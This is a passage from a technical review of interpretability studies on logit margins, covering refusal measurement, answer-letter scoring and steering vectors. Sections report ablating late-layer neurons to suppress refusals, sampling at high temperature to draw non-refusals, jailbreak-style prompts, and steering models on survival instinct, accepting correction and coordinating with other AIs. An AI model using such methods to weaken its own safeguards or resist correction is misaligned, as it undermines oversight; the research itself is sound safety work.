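In the two instruction-tuned models, patching works best ten layers after the probe does. Lu and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning moves the output-usable form of the information to later layers. Steering along the probe's direction corrected none of the wrong answers in Qwen3-0.6B Instruct, which fits the idea that the probe and the output use different directions.

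The evidence for a shift of exactly ten layers is weak. There are only 48 sentences, 24 of each kind. The 14B model answered 19 of the 24 "promised" questions correctly, which leaves only five to correct, and its lift was fairly flat between layers 22 and 27. In the small instruction-tuned model, the best probe for the "promised" sentences alone was at layer 19, which would make the gap seven layers. The search for the best patching layer started at the probe's best layer, so it could not have found an earlier peak. Only the 0.6B models allow a direct comparison before and after instruction tuning.

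In the smaller models, the probes may have learned which verbs go with which answer, since they did much worse on verbs they hadn't seen in training. In the 14B model, a probe's accuracy fell only from 96% to 94% on new verbs.

### A wrong preference that late layers correct

The sources so far report models that represent the right answer internally but output a worse one. *Wrong Before Right* (Deng, 2026) describes the reverse, where the middle layers favour a wrong answer and later layers correct it.

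Deng used 278 pairs of prompts that differ in one element, such as a "not", which reverses the right answer. At each layer, Deng subtracted the second prompt's margin from the first's, as experimenters do in the names task. This removes any preference for one token that is the same under both prompts. Suppose the final margins of "yes" over "no" are +3 and −3, a difference of +6. If the margins halfway through the layers are −0.5 and +0.5, the difference there is −1, which has the opposite sign from the final difference. Deng calls the size of the largest such reversal between 25% and 90% of depth the wrong-dip, which is 1 in this example.

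The first readings came from the logit lens, which may misread middle layers. As a check, Deng copied middle-layer states into a neutral prompt and recorded which token they produced. The reversal generally appeared with this method too, but sometimes differed in size. In Llama 3 8B, it was 0.72 with the lens and 0.023 with the copied states.

If late layers correct these errors, damaging late layers should bring the errors back. In Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, Deng compressed the late MLPs by replacing their weight matrices with simpler approximations. Items with large dips were 3 to 7 times as likely to flip to the wrong answer as items with small ones. Dip size didn't predict flips after the same compression in middle layers, or after 8-bit rounding of the weights throughout the model.

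A more direct test silenced the outputs of the last 15% of layers. In Qwen2.5 7B, accuracy on the negation pairs fell only from 98% to 95%, but 11% of the third of items with the largest dips flipped, compared with none of the third with the smallest. On pairs about who did what to whom, 29.3% of the top third flipped and 3.4% of the bottom third.

Items with large dips might also have small final margins and flip easily for that reason. Deng doesn't rule this out for damage to late layers, but the two measures aren't interchangeable. For rounding to 3 or 4 bits, a small final margin predicted flips moderately well, while the size of the dip hardly predicted them at all.

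The effect of post-training depends on the model family. Using the copied states, Deng compared the average dip in base and instruction-tuned versions:

| Model | Change after instruction tuning |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B and 1.5B | +0.007 and +0.013 (not statistically clear) |
| Qwen2.5 3B | +0.140 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | +0.182 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.058 |
| Llama 3 8B | −0.028 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.031 (not statistically clear) |

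All of these models ordered at least 97% of the pairs correctly at the output, so the difference was not visible in their final answers. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5 1.5B on correct answers brought accuracy on new items to 100% but also increased the dip from 0.129 to 0.360. Adding a penalty for wrong middle-layer margins gave the same accuracy with a dip of 0.043.

Whether the dip predicts errors in free generation is still an open question. Deng had instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B write whole sentences and used another model to judge them. Heavy damage to late layers changed up to 99% of the judged answers, so many that items with large dips couldn't be compared with items with small ones. With milder compression, Llama got worse gradually, but Qwen's accuracy had already fallen to 4% at the mildest setting.

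## Refusing or complying, read from the first words of a reply

Researchers often measure refusal with a single number, taken just before the model writes its first token. Unlike the answers to a true-or-false question, the possible openings of a refusal are hard to list in advance. A refusal can start with "I can't", "Sorry", "As an AI" or a warning about the law, and the words that make it a refusal may come later in the sentence.

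### One number from two lists of words

Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, take a short list of tokens that tend to open refusals, such as "I" and "Sorry", and another of tokens that tend to open compliant replies, such as "Sure" and "Here". The refusal gap is

gap = average logit of the refusal tokens − average logit of the compliant tokens

The sign of the gap predicts whether the model will refuse (positive) or comply (negative). If each list has one token, the gap is an ordinary logit margin. If the lists are longer, the gap is still the dot product of the normalised last state with a single vector, which is the average unembedding vector of the refusal list minus that of the compliance list.

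But the gap no longer gives the odds between refusing and complying. Averaging logits amounts to taking the geometric mean of the probabilities, so one very unlikely word can drag down its whole list. Suppose the logits are 16 for "I", 10 for "Sorry", 7 for "Unfortunately", 13 for "Here", 12 for "Sure" and 5 for "Yes":

| Refusal words | Compliant words | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| "I", "Sorry" | "Sure", "Here" | 13 − 12.5 = +0.5 |
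| "I", "Sorry", "Unfortunately" | "Sure", "Here" | 11 − 12.5 = −1.5 |
| "Sorry" | "Sure", "Here" | 10 − 12.5 = −2.5 |
| "I", "Sorry" | "Sure", "Here", "Yes" | 13 − 10 = +3.0 |

The logits are the same in every row, and "I" is always the top token. Log-sum-exp pooling would fix the second row, because an unlikely word adds almost nothing to a pool, but it would not fix the third. Keeping "I" on the list has a drawback, because a reply that complies can also start with "I", as in "I can help".

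The right list of opening tokens also depends on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) studies a direction in Qwen3-1.7B's states that separates declining to answer from answering wrongly. When this direction is read through the unembedding, the ten highest-scoring tokens are all spellings of "as" (presumably from "As an AI"), and the next is "there". A list with only "I" and "Sorry" would miss that model's most common refusals.

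Liu and colleagues checked how much their results depend on the lists. They ranked neurons by their influence on the gap and compared the top 50 under different lists. Cutting the compliant list from five tokens to two kept 78% to 86% of the neurons, and extending the refusal list from one token to three kept 54%. Using an entirely different refusal token kept only 30%. They consider this last result unsurprising because a different token defines a different direction, but it also means that findings about the refusal gap depend partly on which tokens are chosen.

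### When the gap falls and the model still doesn't comply

In models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, the sign of the gap matched the written reply on 94% to 100% of harmful prompts. A high match rate is easy to reach on these prompts because post-trained models refuse most of them. Qwen3-4B refused 14 of the 16 harmful prompts that Liu and colleagues used to select neurons, so always predicting a refusal would have been right for 88% of them.

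A harder test is to change the gap and see whether the replies change too. In Qwen3-4B, the 50 top-ranked neurons are in the MLPs of layers 29 to 35 (81% to 97% of the model's depth). Switching them off lowered the gap by 64% on the original 16 prompts and by 57% on 200 new ones. Switching off 50 random neurons in the same layers changed it by 0.2%.

The model then answered 520 harmful requests with the 50 neurons off. The form of the reply changed in about 80% of cases, but the model rarely complied:

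- In 296 cases, a formulaic refusal became a warning that the act is illegal or unethical.
- In 96 cases, the reply became unclear, for example by opening like a story or an article.
- In 3 cases, the model complied, with disclaimers.

One reason for the mismatch is that a gap that falls by 64% is still positive, so it still predicts a refusal. Another is that many of the new replies open with words on neither list, such as "Hacking" or "Creating", and the gap is a poor guide to what the model will write when one of these words scores highest. Liu and colleagues conclude that these neurons control which form a refusal takes, not whether the model refuses.

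A separate test in their paper seems to contradict this. With replies to the 16 prompts cut off at 60 tokens, 12 of the 14 refusals supposedly turned into compliance, most likely because the test counted warnings as compliance. The table with this result gives a 49% fall in the gap, while another table gives 64% for the same number of neurons and the same prompts. The caption of the first table describes the gap as "max-pooled", which would mean taking the highest logit in each list instead of the average. That would change the first row of the invented example from +0.5 to +3.

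*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports a similar shift in wording in Gemma-2-9B-it. At layer 9 (21% of depth), the features it examined mostly concerned the content of requests, such as step-by-step guides and chemical reactions. At layer 31 (74%), they concerned apologies and safety warnings. Removing one group of features at layer 31 reduced formal refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 75%. Another 15% of replies changed the subject or the framing without refusing outright, and the remaining 10% did neither.

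The importance of late MLPs varies between models. Switching off 50 neurons chosen in the same way lowered the gap by 39% in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B, but had no effect in Gemma-2-9B. Post-training also need not change these neurons directly. When Liu and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B, all the weight changes above their threshold were in attention, and none involved the 50 neurons. The neurons are therefore probably responding to changed inputs, which fits Zhou's finding that late MLPs need the post-trained model's earlier states to have their usual effect.

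### A check against the whole distribution

Since a margin covers only a few tokens, it could miss much of what an intervention does. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, tested this in Gemma 2 2B. They measured the margin between the steered model's top token and the unsteered model's, at each position in the reply where the two differed. They compared this with a measure that uses the whole vocabulary:

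directional KL = KL(unsteered ‖ patched) − KL(steered ‖ patched)

This measure is high when the patched model's distribution is far from the unsteered model's and close to the steered model's. Cheng and colleagues used each measure to select the connections that carry the effect of steering, and the resulting circuits performed almost equally well.

This supports using margins to rank components, with two qualifications. The paper defines a circuit's performance by the margin it recovers, which may favour circuits selected by margin. And the two tokens were the models' own top choices at each position, so the result doesn't extend to fixed lists of refusal words. For another purpose, Cheng and colleagues use a score that would catch a third word, the log-odds of the refusal tokens against all other tokens:

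score = ln(P / (1 − P)), where P is the combined probability of the refusal tokens

If the model switches from "I'm sorry" to the warning "Hacking is illegal", this score falls even when no compliant word becomes more likely, which would wrongly suggest a move away from refusal.

### Where refusal words come first

Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, traced the wording of refusals through the 28 layers, or blocks, of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When the model always chose its most likely token, 87 of its 91 refusals of harmful prompts began "I'm sorry, but I". Howard and colleagues applied the logit lens to 17 of these replies, at the position where the model writes "sorry".

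At block 18 (64% of depth), "sorry" ranked first in none of the 17 replies. It ranked first in 14 at block 22 (79%) and in all 17 by block 23 (82%). The token that begins the actual refusal ("cannot", or the first part of "can't" or "don't") also ranked first in none at block 18, but in 10 at block 22 and in 15 after the last block.

That last figure should be 17, because every token in these replies was the model's top choice when it was generated. Rounding could explain the two misses if "cannot" and "can" were nearly tied. So could normalising the last state twice, an error Ruscio and Thompson found in their own code.

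Howard and colleagues caution that these readings show when particular words become the leading prediction, not where the model decides to refuse. "I'm" is already in the text when the model predicts "sorry", so the refusal may be well under way. A linear classifier could predict refusal from the state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, with an AUC between 0.992 and 0.996 in all seven models tested.

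### Evidence that the start settles the outcome

Reasoning models are a good test of early commitment because they write a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained a linear classifier on the last-layer state at the first thinking token to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal. Its balanced accuracy was 0.763 to 0.878 across four models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on refusals and on compliant answers, so guessing gives 0.5. A classifier that saw only the text of that token did little better than chance.

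Ri and colleagues then kept the first 20% of a chain of thought and sampled eight final answers from that point. If a share q of the answers are refusals, the variation is

4q(1 − q)

which is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. The average was below 0.2 in every model, and a value of 0.2 corresponds to a split of about 95 to 5. The outcome therefore rarely changed after the first fifth of the thinking.

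Still, an outcome can be predictable before it is settled. The classifier was wrong in roughly 12% to 24% of cases on this balanced measure, and it may partly detect which kinds of prompt the model tends to refuse. Letting the models think at all changed the majority outcome for 3% to 30% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt.

The first token can also affect whether the reply is safe. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied smaller models trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Making the models begin with the word "Safety" reduced the share of unsafe replies to harmful requests from 37% to 4% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 49% to 20% in the 7-billion-parameter model.

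### The same opening, a different outcome

The refusal gap would nevertheless be useless in these models. Yang and colleagues found that most of the models' replies begin with "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model eventually refuses, so a gap between "Sorry" and "Okay" would predict compliance nearly every time. In one reading of the last layer, "Okay" had a probability of 55%, "Alright" 45% and "I" almost zero.

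A required answer format can also hide a refusal. According to *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), when a question must be answered with a letter, the probability of refusal words stays near zero at every layer, even if the model refuses the same question when it is open-ended.

Some replies start by offering help and then refuse, such as "I can help you with creative writing, but I cannot generate fake reviews". Howard and colleagues found only 31 clear cases among 8,512 refusals by seven models that always wrote their most likely next token. In these cases, the refusal began a median of 22 tokens into the reply. Unfamiliar openings were a much more common problem. The researchers' detector, which compares the start of a reply with known refusal phrases, missed 715 of the refusals (8.4%). Of these, 263 began by deflecting, for example with "I understand you're looking for", and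 188 began by objecting to the request or its premise.

How strongly the first words of a reply influence the rest also depends on the model's training. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained two models to respond the same way whether or not the reply began with a compliant opening. After this training, such an opening no longer made the models more likely to comply.

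Sampling can also produce different replies to the same prompt. Suppose a refusal opener's logit is 6 higher than a compliant opener's, these are the only two options, and the first token determines whether the reply complies. At temperature 1, the chance of at least one compliant reply in ten is 2.4%. At temperature 2, the margin is effectively 3 and the chance is 38%. Howard and colleagues drew ten samples at temperature 2 for prompts that the models refuse when they always choose the most likely token. Depending on the model, 14.5% to 38.2% of the prompts produced at least one coherent reply that wasn't a refusal.

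But a different opening usually didn't mean a different outcome. This is how Qwen2.5-7B's samples changed on harmful prompts:

| Type of reply | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal with a standard opening | 72.5% | 47.3% |
| Refusal in other words | 23.1% | 45.2% |
| Coherent reply that isn't a refusal | 4.3% | 6.2% |
| Garbled or unclear | 0.1% | 1.2% |

Standard refusal openings fell by 25 percentage points, while replies that weren't refusals rose by only 2. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* says that a reply's opening shows a tendency but doesn't guarantee how the rest of the reply will go.

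For some prompts, whether the model refuses does depend on the chain of thought. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) examines prompts for which one chain of thought leads to a refusal and another to compliance, although repeated answers from the same chain nearly always agree. The researchers selected the prompts for this pattern, so the results show that it occurs but not how often. This finding is compatible with the results of Ri and colleagues, since both studies find little variation once enough of the thinking is fixed.

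### Following the margin through the reply

An experimenter can avoid relying on the first position by computing the margin at every token. Park, Park and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Attack Success Rate* for 720 replies by four models to harmful requests phrased to get around refusals. Their margin has the opposite sign to the refusal gap, so positive values mean that compliant words score higher. They average only the ten highest logits in each list so that unlikely words don't lower the average.

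The average margin over the first five tokens distinguished harmful replies from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.771. This is well above chance (0.5), but ranking replies by the margin would still put about one in four harmful-harmless pairs in the wrong order.

The margin also changed sign during many replies. In 40.0% of the harmless replies and only 7.7% of the harmful ones, it favoured compliance before the first token but refusal on average over the whole reply. It stayed on the compliant side in another 49.7% of the harmless replies. Its sign at the first position would therefore have been misleading for many of the harmless replies, whereas Liu and colleagues report 94% to 100% agreement. The requests and the word lists both differ, so either could be responsible.

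Zero may also be the wrong dividing line. Park and colleagues point out that a positive margin in Qwen doesn't mean the same as a positive margin in Llama. To compare models, they place the average for successful attempts on a scale set by two reference groups:

position = (successful − harmful) / (harmless − harmful)

Here "harmful" is the average over all the harmful requests, and "harmless" is the average over harmless requests in the same format. A position of 0 matches the harmful average and 1 matches the harmless average. This corrects for a model's general lean towards one list, but not for a list that leaves out the words the model uses.

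A further problem with tracking a margin is that the two word lists may not fit later positions. Liu and colleagues give an example from Qwen3.5-2B with ten neurons switched off. When asked to confirm that London is the capital of France, the model first agreed, then said that the capital is Paris. The margin of "No" over "Yes" rose from −4.55 at position 4 to +4.02 at position 7. They interpret this as the model's knowledge taking over from a trained habit. The text did change course, but neither "Yes" nor "No" is a likely next word in the middle of that sentence. The margin there can still reflect a change in the model's state, but it no longer measures a choice the model is about to make.

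## Answer letters compared with written answers

A multiple-choice question names the permitted answers, so experimenters can compare the logits of the answer letters instead of listing a reply's possible openings. With options labelled A to D, they compare four logits at the first position of the reply and take the highest as the model's choice. Many tests of knowledge and opinion work this way, and studies of steering often use the margin between two such letters. But a model may start its reply with something other than a letter, and the choice it eventually writes can differ from the letter with the highest logit.

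### How often the letter and the text differ

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared answer letters with written answers in six chat models. They gave the models questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects with four options per question, and told them to reply with only a single letter. For each question, they recorded the letter with the highest log probability at the first position of the reply. They then let the model write a reply, always taking its most probable token, and used a trained classifier to extract the choice from the text.

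| Model | Letter and text differ | Accuracy by first letter | Accuracy by text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 65.9% | 66.3% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 51.2% | 52.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% |

In Llama 2 7B, the answer letter and the written answer differed on 51.4% of questions, but their accuracy differed by only 6.1 percentage points. The accuracy gap is smaller because a switch from one wrong option to another leaves accuracy unchanged, and switches from right to wrong partly cancel switches from wrong to right.

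The top-scoring letter can differ from the written answer because the model begins with a preamble. If the reply starts with "Sure", the top-scoring letter is only the most likely of four unlikely tokens. Gemma 7B usually started by repeating "Answer:", which puts the letter in third position. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports that Gemma's first-position letter differed from its written answer on 56.8% of questions, and that its accuracy was 30.2% by letter and 50.8% by text. Reading the letter at the third position made Gemma's answers slightly more stable under changes to the question, but still less stable than its written answers.

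Refusals also cause mismatches. Llama 2 7B refused every question in MMLU's moral scenarios subject, but comparing letters still produces an answer. Some letters also gain probability for reasons unrelated to the question. When the prompt included a sample reading "Answer: C", "C" was Llama 2 70B's top letter on about 85% of survey questions, compared with 32% when the prompt only told it to start with a letter. Its written choices varied more than its top letters.

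A letter can also be an ordinary word. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C", which a first-token test would count as A.

Sampling adds disagreement even when the reply starts with the answer letter. If the model gives A a probability of 60% and B 40%, A is always the top letter, but 40% of sampled replies start with B. *Agree to Disagree?* (2025), which compares the two kinds of test for how models use people's pronouns, relates the minimum rate of disagreement to how dominant the most likely token is. Sampling can't explain the MMLU figures, because those models always output their most likely token.

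*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) divides wrong answers into two kinds: the model answers with none of the candidates, or it picks the wrong one. For the second kind, the paper uses a margin like Ruscio and Thompson's selection margin, but compares only the candidates, so a positive value doesn't show that the model will answer with one of them.

### Newer models and models that reason first

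The mismatch can be nearly total in newer models when a prompt contains two competing instructions. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models a short note about a passage and a multiple-choice question on it. They asked the models to forecast how many of 100 readers who saw only the note would answer correctly, choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. But the quoted question ended with an instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and Qwen3-4B's top token was a letter on 118 of 120 prompts. In one example, "A" had a probability of almost 1, and the five forecasts together had a probability of about 5 in a trillion. The model wrote "A" and then, on the next line, "50".

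Rescaling the five probabilities to sum to 1 still gives a forecast, but it was no better than chance at predicting whether a reader would be right (AUC 0.493, averaged over three Qwen3 models). Starting the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised the AUC to 0.615. It also raised the median combined probability of the options from below one half to above it in all nine models that Guo and colleagues scored with this prompt.

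A margin can still be useful when the combined probability is low. Guo and colleagues also examined a confidence measure from lm-polygraph, a software library for estimating uncertainty. The measure is the probability that a model gives to the word "True" when asked whether its own answer is (A) True or (B) False. With their thinking mode off, the Qwen3 models usually began with a letter or a label instead of either word. On MMLU questions, "True" and "False" together had a median probability of at most 1.2 in 10 billion.

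The probability of "True" alone predicted correctness no better than chance on MMLU, and worse than chance on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. Normalising it over "True" and "False" gave AUCs of 0.660 and 0.860 respectively. The margin between two tokens can therefore be informative even when the model would almost never write either of them. A low combined probability for the options is a sign that something is wrong, but only a comparison with known outcomes can show whether the margin is still informative.

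Small changes to the prompt can also shift answer probabilities. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) required models to answer with a letter, with the instruction either added to the user's last message or placed in a separate one. In the one model with results for both versions, the probability of the option of interest differed by a factor of ten in 178 to 207 of 504 cases. For an unlikely option, a factor of ten is about 2.3 logits, which is larger than most of the steering effects on the choice between pain and pleasure.

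In models that reason before answering, the first token usually begins the reasoning, so its margin may have little to do with the answer. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) forced models to start with each of their 20 most likely first tokens and checked whether the finished answers were correct. On school mathematics questions, the instruction-tuned Gemma 4 31B gave its most likely first token a probability of 0.995 and the twentieth about 3 in 10 million, a margin of nearly 15 logits. Yet its accuracy was almost the same whichever of the 20 it started with. In the base model, less likely first tokens led to lower accuracy.

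Outside researchers can't make the comparison for some reasoning models. *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning with fables, notes that o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 did not provide the necessary log probabilities.

### Steering scored by two letters

Steering studies often use questions with two options, one of which matches a behaviour such as seeking wealth or accepting correction. Tan, Chanin and colleagues built a vector for each of 40 such datasets in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024). They ran each question twice, once with the matching letter appended and once with the other, and averaged the difference between the two states at the letter. They then added multiples of each vector at the last token of new questions, at layer 13 of 32 (41% of depth) in Llama 2 7B Chat and layer 21 of 40 (53%) in Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. These middle layers worked best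 on a separate set of questions.

Their measure of the model's inclination, called propensity, is a logit margin:

propensity = logit of the matching letter − logit of the other letter

Steerability is the slope of a straight line fitted to the propensities at seven strengths from −1.5 to +1.5. For example, if strengths of −1, 0 and +1 gave propensities of −0.5, 1.0 and 2.5, the steerability would be 1.5 logits per unit of strength. A negative slope means the vector has the opposite of its intended effect.

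Slopes varied greatly between questions about the same behaviour, and in several datasets nearly half were negative. The answer letters explain part of this. Tan and colleagues had assigned A and B to the matching answer equally often, but many vectors worked better when it was one particular letter, which differed between datasets. Correcting for a model's general preference for A wouldn't help, because the correction shifts the margin by the same amount at every steering strength and leaves the slope unchanged.

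In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues compared seven ways of constructing the training prompts for steering vectors, using 36 datasets and Llama 2 7B Chat, again at layer 13. Every version raised the margin on average across the datasets, but the margin fell in 29% to 43% of individual cases, depending on the version. In single datasets the share ranged from 3% to 50%, and 50% is what one would expect from a vector unrelated to the behaviour.

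Five invented questions show how an average can hide this:

| Question | Margin before | Margin after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | +2.0 | +3.0 |
| 2 | +0.5 | +3.0 | +2.5 |
| 3 | −3.0 | −1.0 | +2.0 |
| 4 | +0.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| 5 | +2.0 | +1.3 | −0.7 |

The average margin rises by 1.2 logits, although the margin moves the wrong way on two of the five questions. The matching letter has the higher logit on three questions both before and after steering, because question 1 switches to the matching letter and question 4 switches away from it. The share of wrong-way cases doesn't show the change in answers either, since question 5 counts as a wrong-way case and question 3 as a success, but neither answer changes.

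Some wrong-way cases may come from questions on which the model already favoured the matching answer. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, examined these questions separately in a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. Steering with the average difference lowered the probability of the matching letter on these questions for all seven behaviours they tested, by 7 to 53 percentage points. They point out that the method is designed to turn non-matching states into matching ones, without accounting for its effect on states that already match.

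### What predicts a reliable vector

Two properties of the training data help predict how well a steering vector works. Braun and colleagues describe both, and Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), extends the analysis.

The first is directional agreement, the cosine similarity between the steering vector and the difference from each training question. Suppose two questions give differences of (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2). Their average, the steering vector, is (1, 0), and each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with it. Differences of (1, 3) and (1, −3) have the same average, but each has a similarity of only 0.32 with it, so the steering vector describes neither question well. Datasets with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer wrong-way cases.

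The second is how well the matching and non-matching states separate along the steering direction. Braun and colleagues measure this with a d′ like the one used for authorship judgements, dividing the distance between the two groups' averages by the typical spread around them. Datasets whose two groups overlapped were harder to steer.

Braun concludes that adding one fixed vector is too simple for behaviours that the model doesn't represent along a single direction. The evidence is a correlation across datasets in one model, so experimenters can use it to identify behaviours that need care, but it doesn't establish the cause. Vectors from the seven kinds of training prompt also performed about equally well, even though the cosine similarity between them ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Quite different directions can therefore move the same margin, which makes it harder to call any of them the model's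 representation of a behaviour.

### The same methods scored on written text

Im and Li also tested steering on written replies. They compared four ways of computing a vector, all at layer 13, first with answer letters and then with open questions, where GPT-4 rated from 1 to 10 how well each reply matched the behaviour. The table gives their results for the average difference and for a vector taken from a trained classifier. The letter gap, calculated from their figures, is the average probability of the matching letter under positive steering minus its average probability under negative steering. The rating gap is the same difference for GPT-4's ratings.

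| Behaviour | Letter gap, average difference | Letter gap, classifier | Rating gap, average difference | Rating gap, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing requests | 64 points | 30 points | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Accepting correction | 61 points | 42 points | 2.28 | 7.58 |
| Coordinating with other AIs | 55 points | 20 points | 0.22 | −0.10 |
| Self-awareness | 50 points | 23 points | 0.76 | 0.00 |
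| Survival instinct | 40 points | 9 points | 0.89 | 1.46 |
| Wealth seeking | 36 points | 20 points | 0.44 | 2.52 |
| One-boxing (in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory) | 33 points | 17 points | 2.66 | 0.09 |

With answer letters, the average difference had a larger effect than the classifier's vector on all seven behaviours. With written answers, the classifier's vector had the larger effect on three of the seven, and its effect on accepting correction was more than three times that of the average difference.

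Letter answers and written answers also rank the behaviours differently. For the average difference, refusal had the largest letter gap but a rating gap of only 0.40, while one-boxing had the smallest letter gap and the largest rating gap. The rank correlation between the two gaps is −0.46. Seven behaviours are far too few to conclude that the true relation is negative, but the letter results clearly didn't predict the written ones here.

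The two tests differ in their vectors and strengths as well as in the measure. Im and Li computed new vectors for the open questions, using whole answers instead of letters. They also chose the best strength up to 3 for the letters, but used a strength of 1 in each direction for the written replies. A cleaner comparison would apply the same vector at the same strength in both tests.

Becker, Chu and Lao (2026), in *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference*, report that extreme steering strengths raise the logit difference but make replies less coherent and cause their meaning to drift.

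### How large a shift has to be

Becker and colleagues count a logit shift above 0.2 as significant, but they justify the number as a threshold for a different quantity, the cosine similarity between two vectors. They cite research on how well a text-similarity score agrees with human ratings, which doesn't show that a shift of 0.2 logits matters.

Such a shift multiplies the odds by 1.22. Its effect on the answer depends on the starting margin:

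| Margin before | Probability before | Probability after +0.2 | Answer if the model always takes the top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3.0 | 4.7% | 5.7% | Unchanged |
| −0.1 | 47.5% | 52.5% | Changes |
| 0.0 | 50.0% | 55.0% | Breaks a tie |
| +2.0 | 88.1% | 90.0% | Unchanged |

A model that always takes its top token changes its answer only if the margin crosses zero. When a model samples, a shift of 0.2 logits slightly changes the probability of each answer at every starting margin, counting only the two options. At a temperature of 0.5, that shift has the effect of 0.4 logits. In bfloat16, a shift of 0.2 can be less than two rounding steps. Reporting the share of questions on which the answer changed, along with the starting margins, is more informative than reporting the share above any fixed threshold.

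Near-ties are also hard to predict. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) studies how models pick a number when any of 30 candidates would be correct, and estimates how an intervention will change the candidates' probabilities. In one case, the estimate removed 88.9% of the prediction error for the whole distribution but still put 17 ahead of 15 by 0.11, whereas 15 came out ahead in the actual run. The researchers picked this case because the answer switched, so it shows only that such errors occur. Both numbers begin with "1", so a margin measured at the first digit would have missed the switch.

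### Raising one token can raise its rival more

A margin can also fall when an intervention raises the target token's logit. Moving the last state along the target's unembedding vector, as in Ruscio and Thompson's edit, also raises the logits of tokens with similar vectors. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, prove that a rival's logit can rise more than the target's if the rival's vector is long enough. For example, if the target's vector has length 1, the rival's has length 1.5, and their cosine similarity is 0.8, a move of 1 raises the target's logit by 1.0 and the rival's by 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, so the margin falls by 0.2. The rival can't gain more than the target if the two vectors have the same length.

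Moving the state along the logit difference direction raises the margin as much as possible for a given distance. Khorasani and colleagues compared raising the margin with raising only the target logit in Llama 3 8B Instruct, on sentences where the model has to choose between a singular and a plural verb. They scored each edit by how completely it changed a separate classifier's output from singular to plural or the reverse, where 1 is a complete change. Raising the margin scored 0.941, and raising only the target logit scored 0.741. The classifier was applied to the edited states rather than to written text, so the test doesn't show how either edit would affect a full sentence.

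### The logit lens as a guide to steering

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) uses the logit lens to predict where steering will work. For each layer, Billa calculated the share of prompts on which the lens ranks the right next token first. To steer the model towards a chosen target answer, Billa subtracted its average state on prompts with other answers from its average state on prompts with the target answer, then added the difference to its states on the prompts with other answers. Billa then recorded how much the target's probability rose.

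Across 24 sets of prompts with two possible answers each, the highest lens accuracy at any layer correlated with the largest rise in the target's probability under steering (rank correlation 0.86 to 0.91, depending on the model). For continents, lens accuracy reached 0.70, and steering raised the target's probability by 77 percentage points in Llama 8B. For odd and even numbers, lens accuracy stayed below 0.05, and the rise was typically under 1 point.

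The method also helps to choose a layer. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, lens accuracy was zero up to layer 15 (58% of depth) for five broader groups of prompts, such as arithmetic and capital cities. It rose sharply between layers 18 and 24 (69% to 92% of depth). For prompts whose answer was "London", steering towards "Paris" worked at layer 22 (85% of depth) but had no effect in the middle of the model. A more flexible classifier could often read the answers from much earlier layers.

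The correlations between lens accuracy and steering effects should be interpreted cautiously, partly because both increase with depth. When Billa controlled for depth, the correlation across layers in Gemma fell from 0.78 to 0.51, although the second figure also uses a different type of correlation. Among the five broader groups, which differ in format and number of possible answers, lens accuracy did not clearly predict which groups could be steered (correlation 0.18). Billa built the two-answer sets to remove those differences.

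Much of the relationship also follows from how the output step computes logits. If the lens ranks the target first on one set of prompts and not on the other, the states in the first set usually extend further along the target's unembedding vector. The difference between the two sets' average states then points partly along that vector, so adding it at a late layer directly raises the target's logit. Billa offers a similar explanation and supports it by applying the unembedding to the steering vector itself. The resulting score for the target correlated with the rise in its probability at 0.73 to 0.84.

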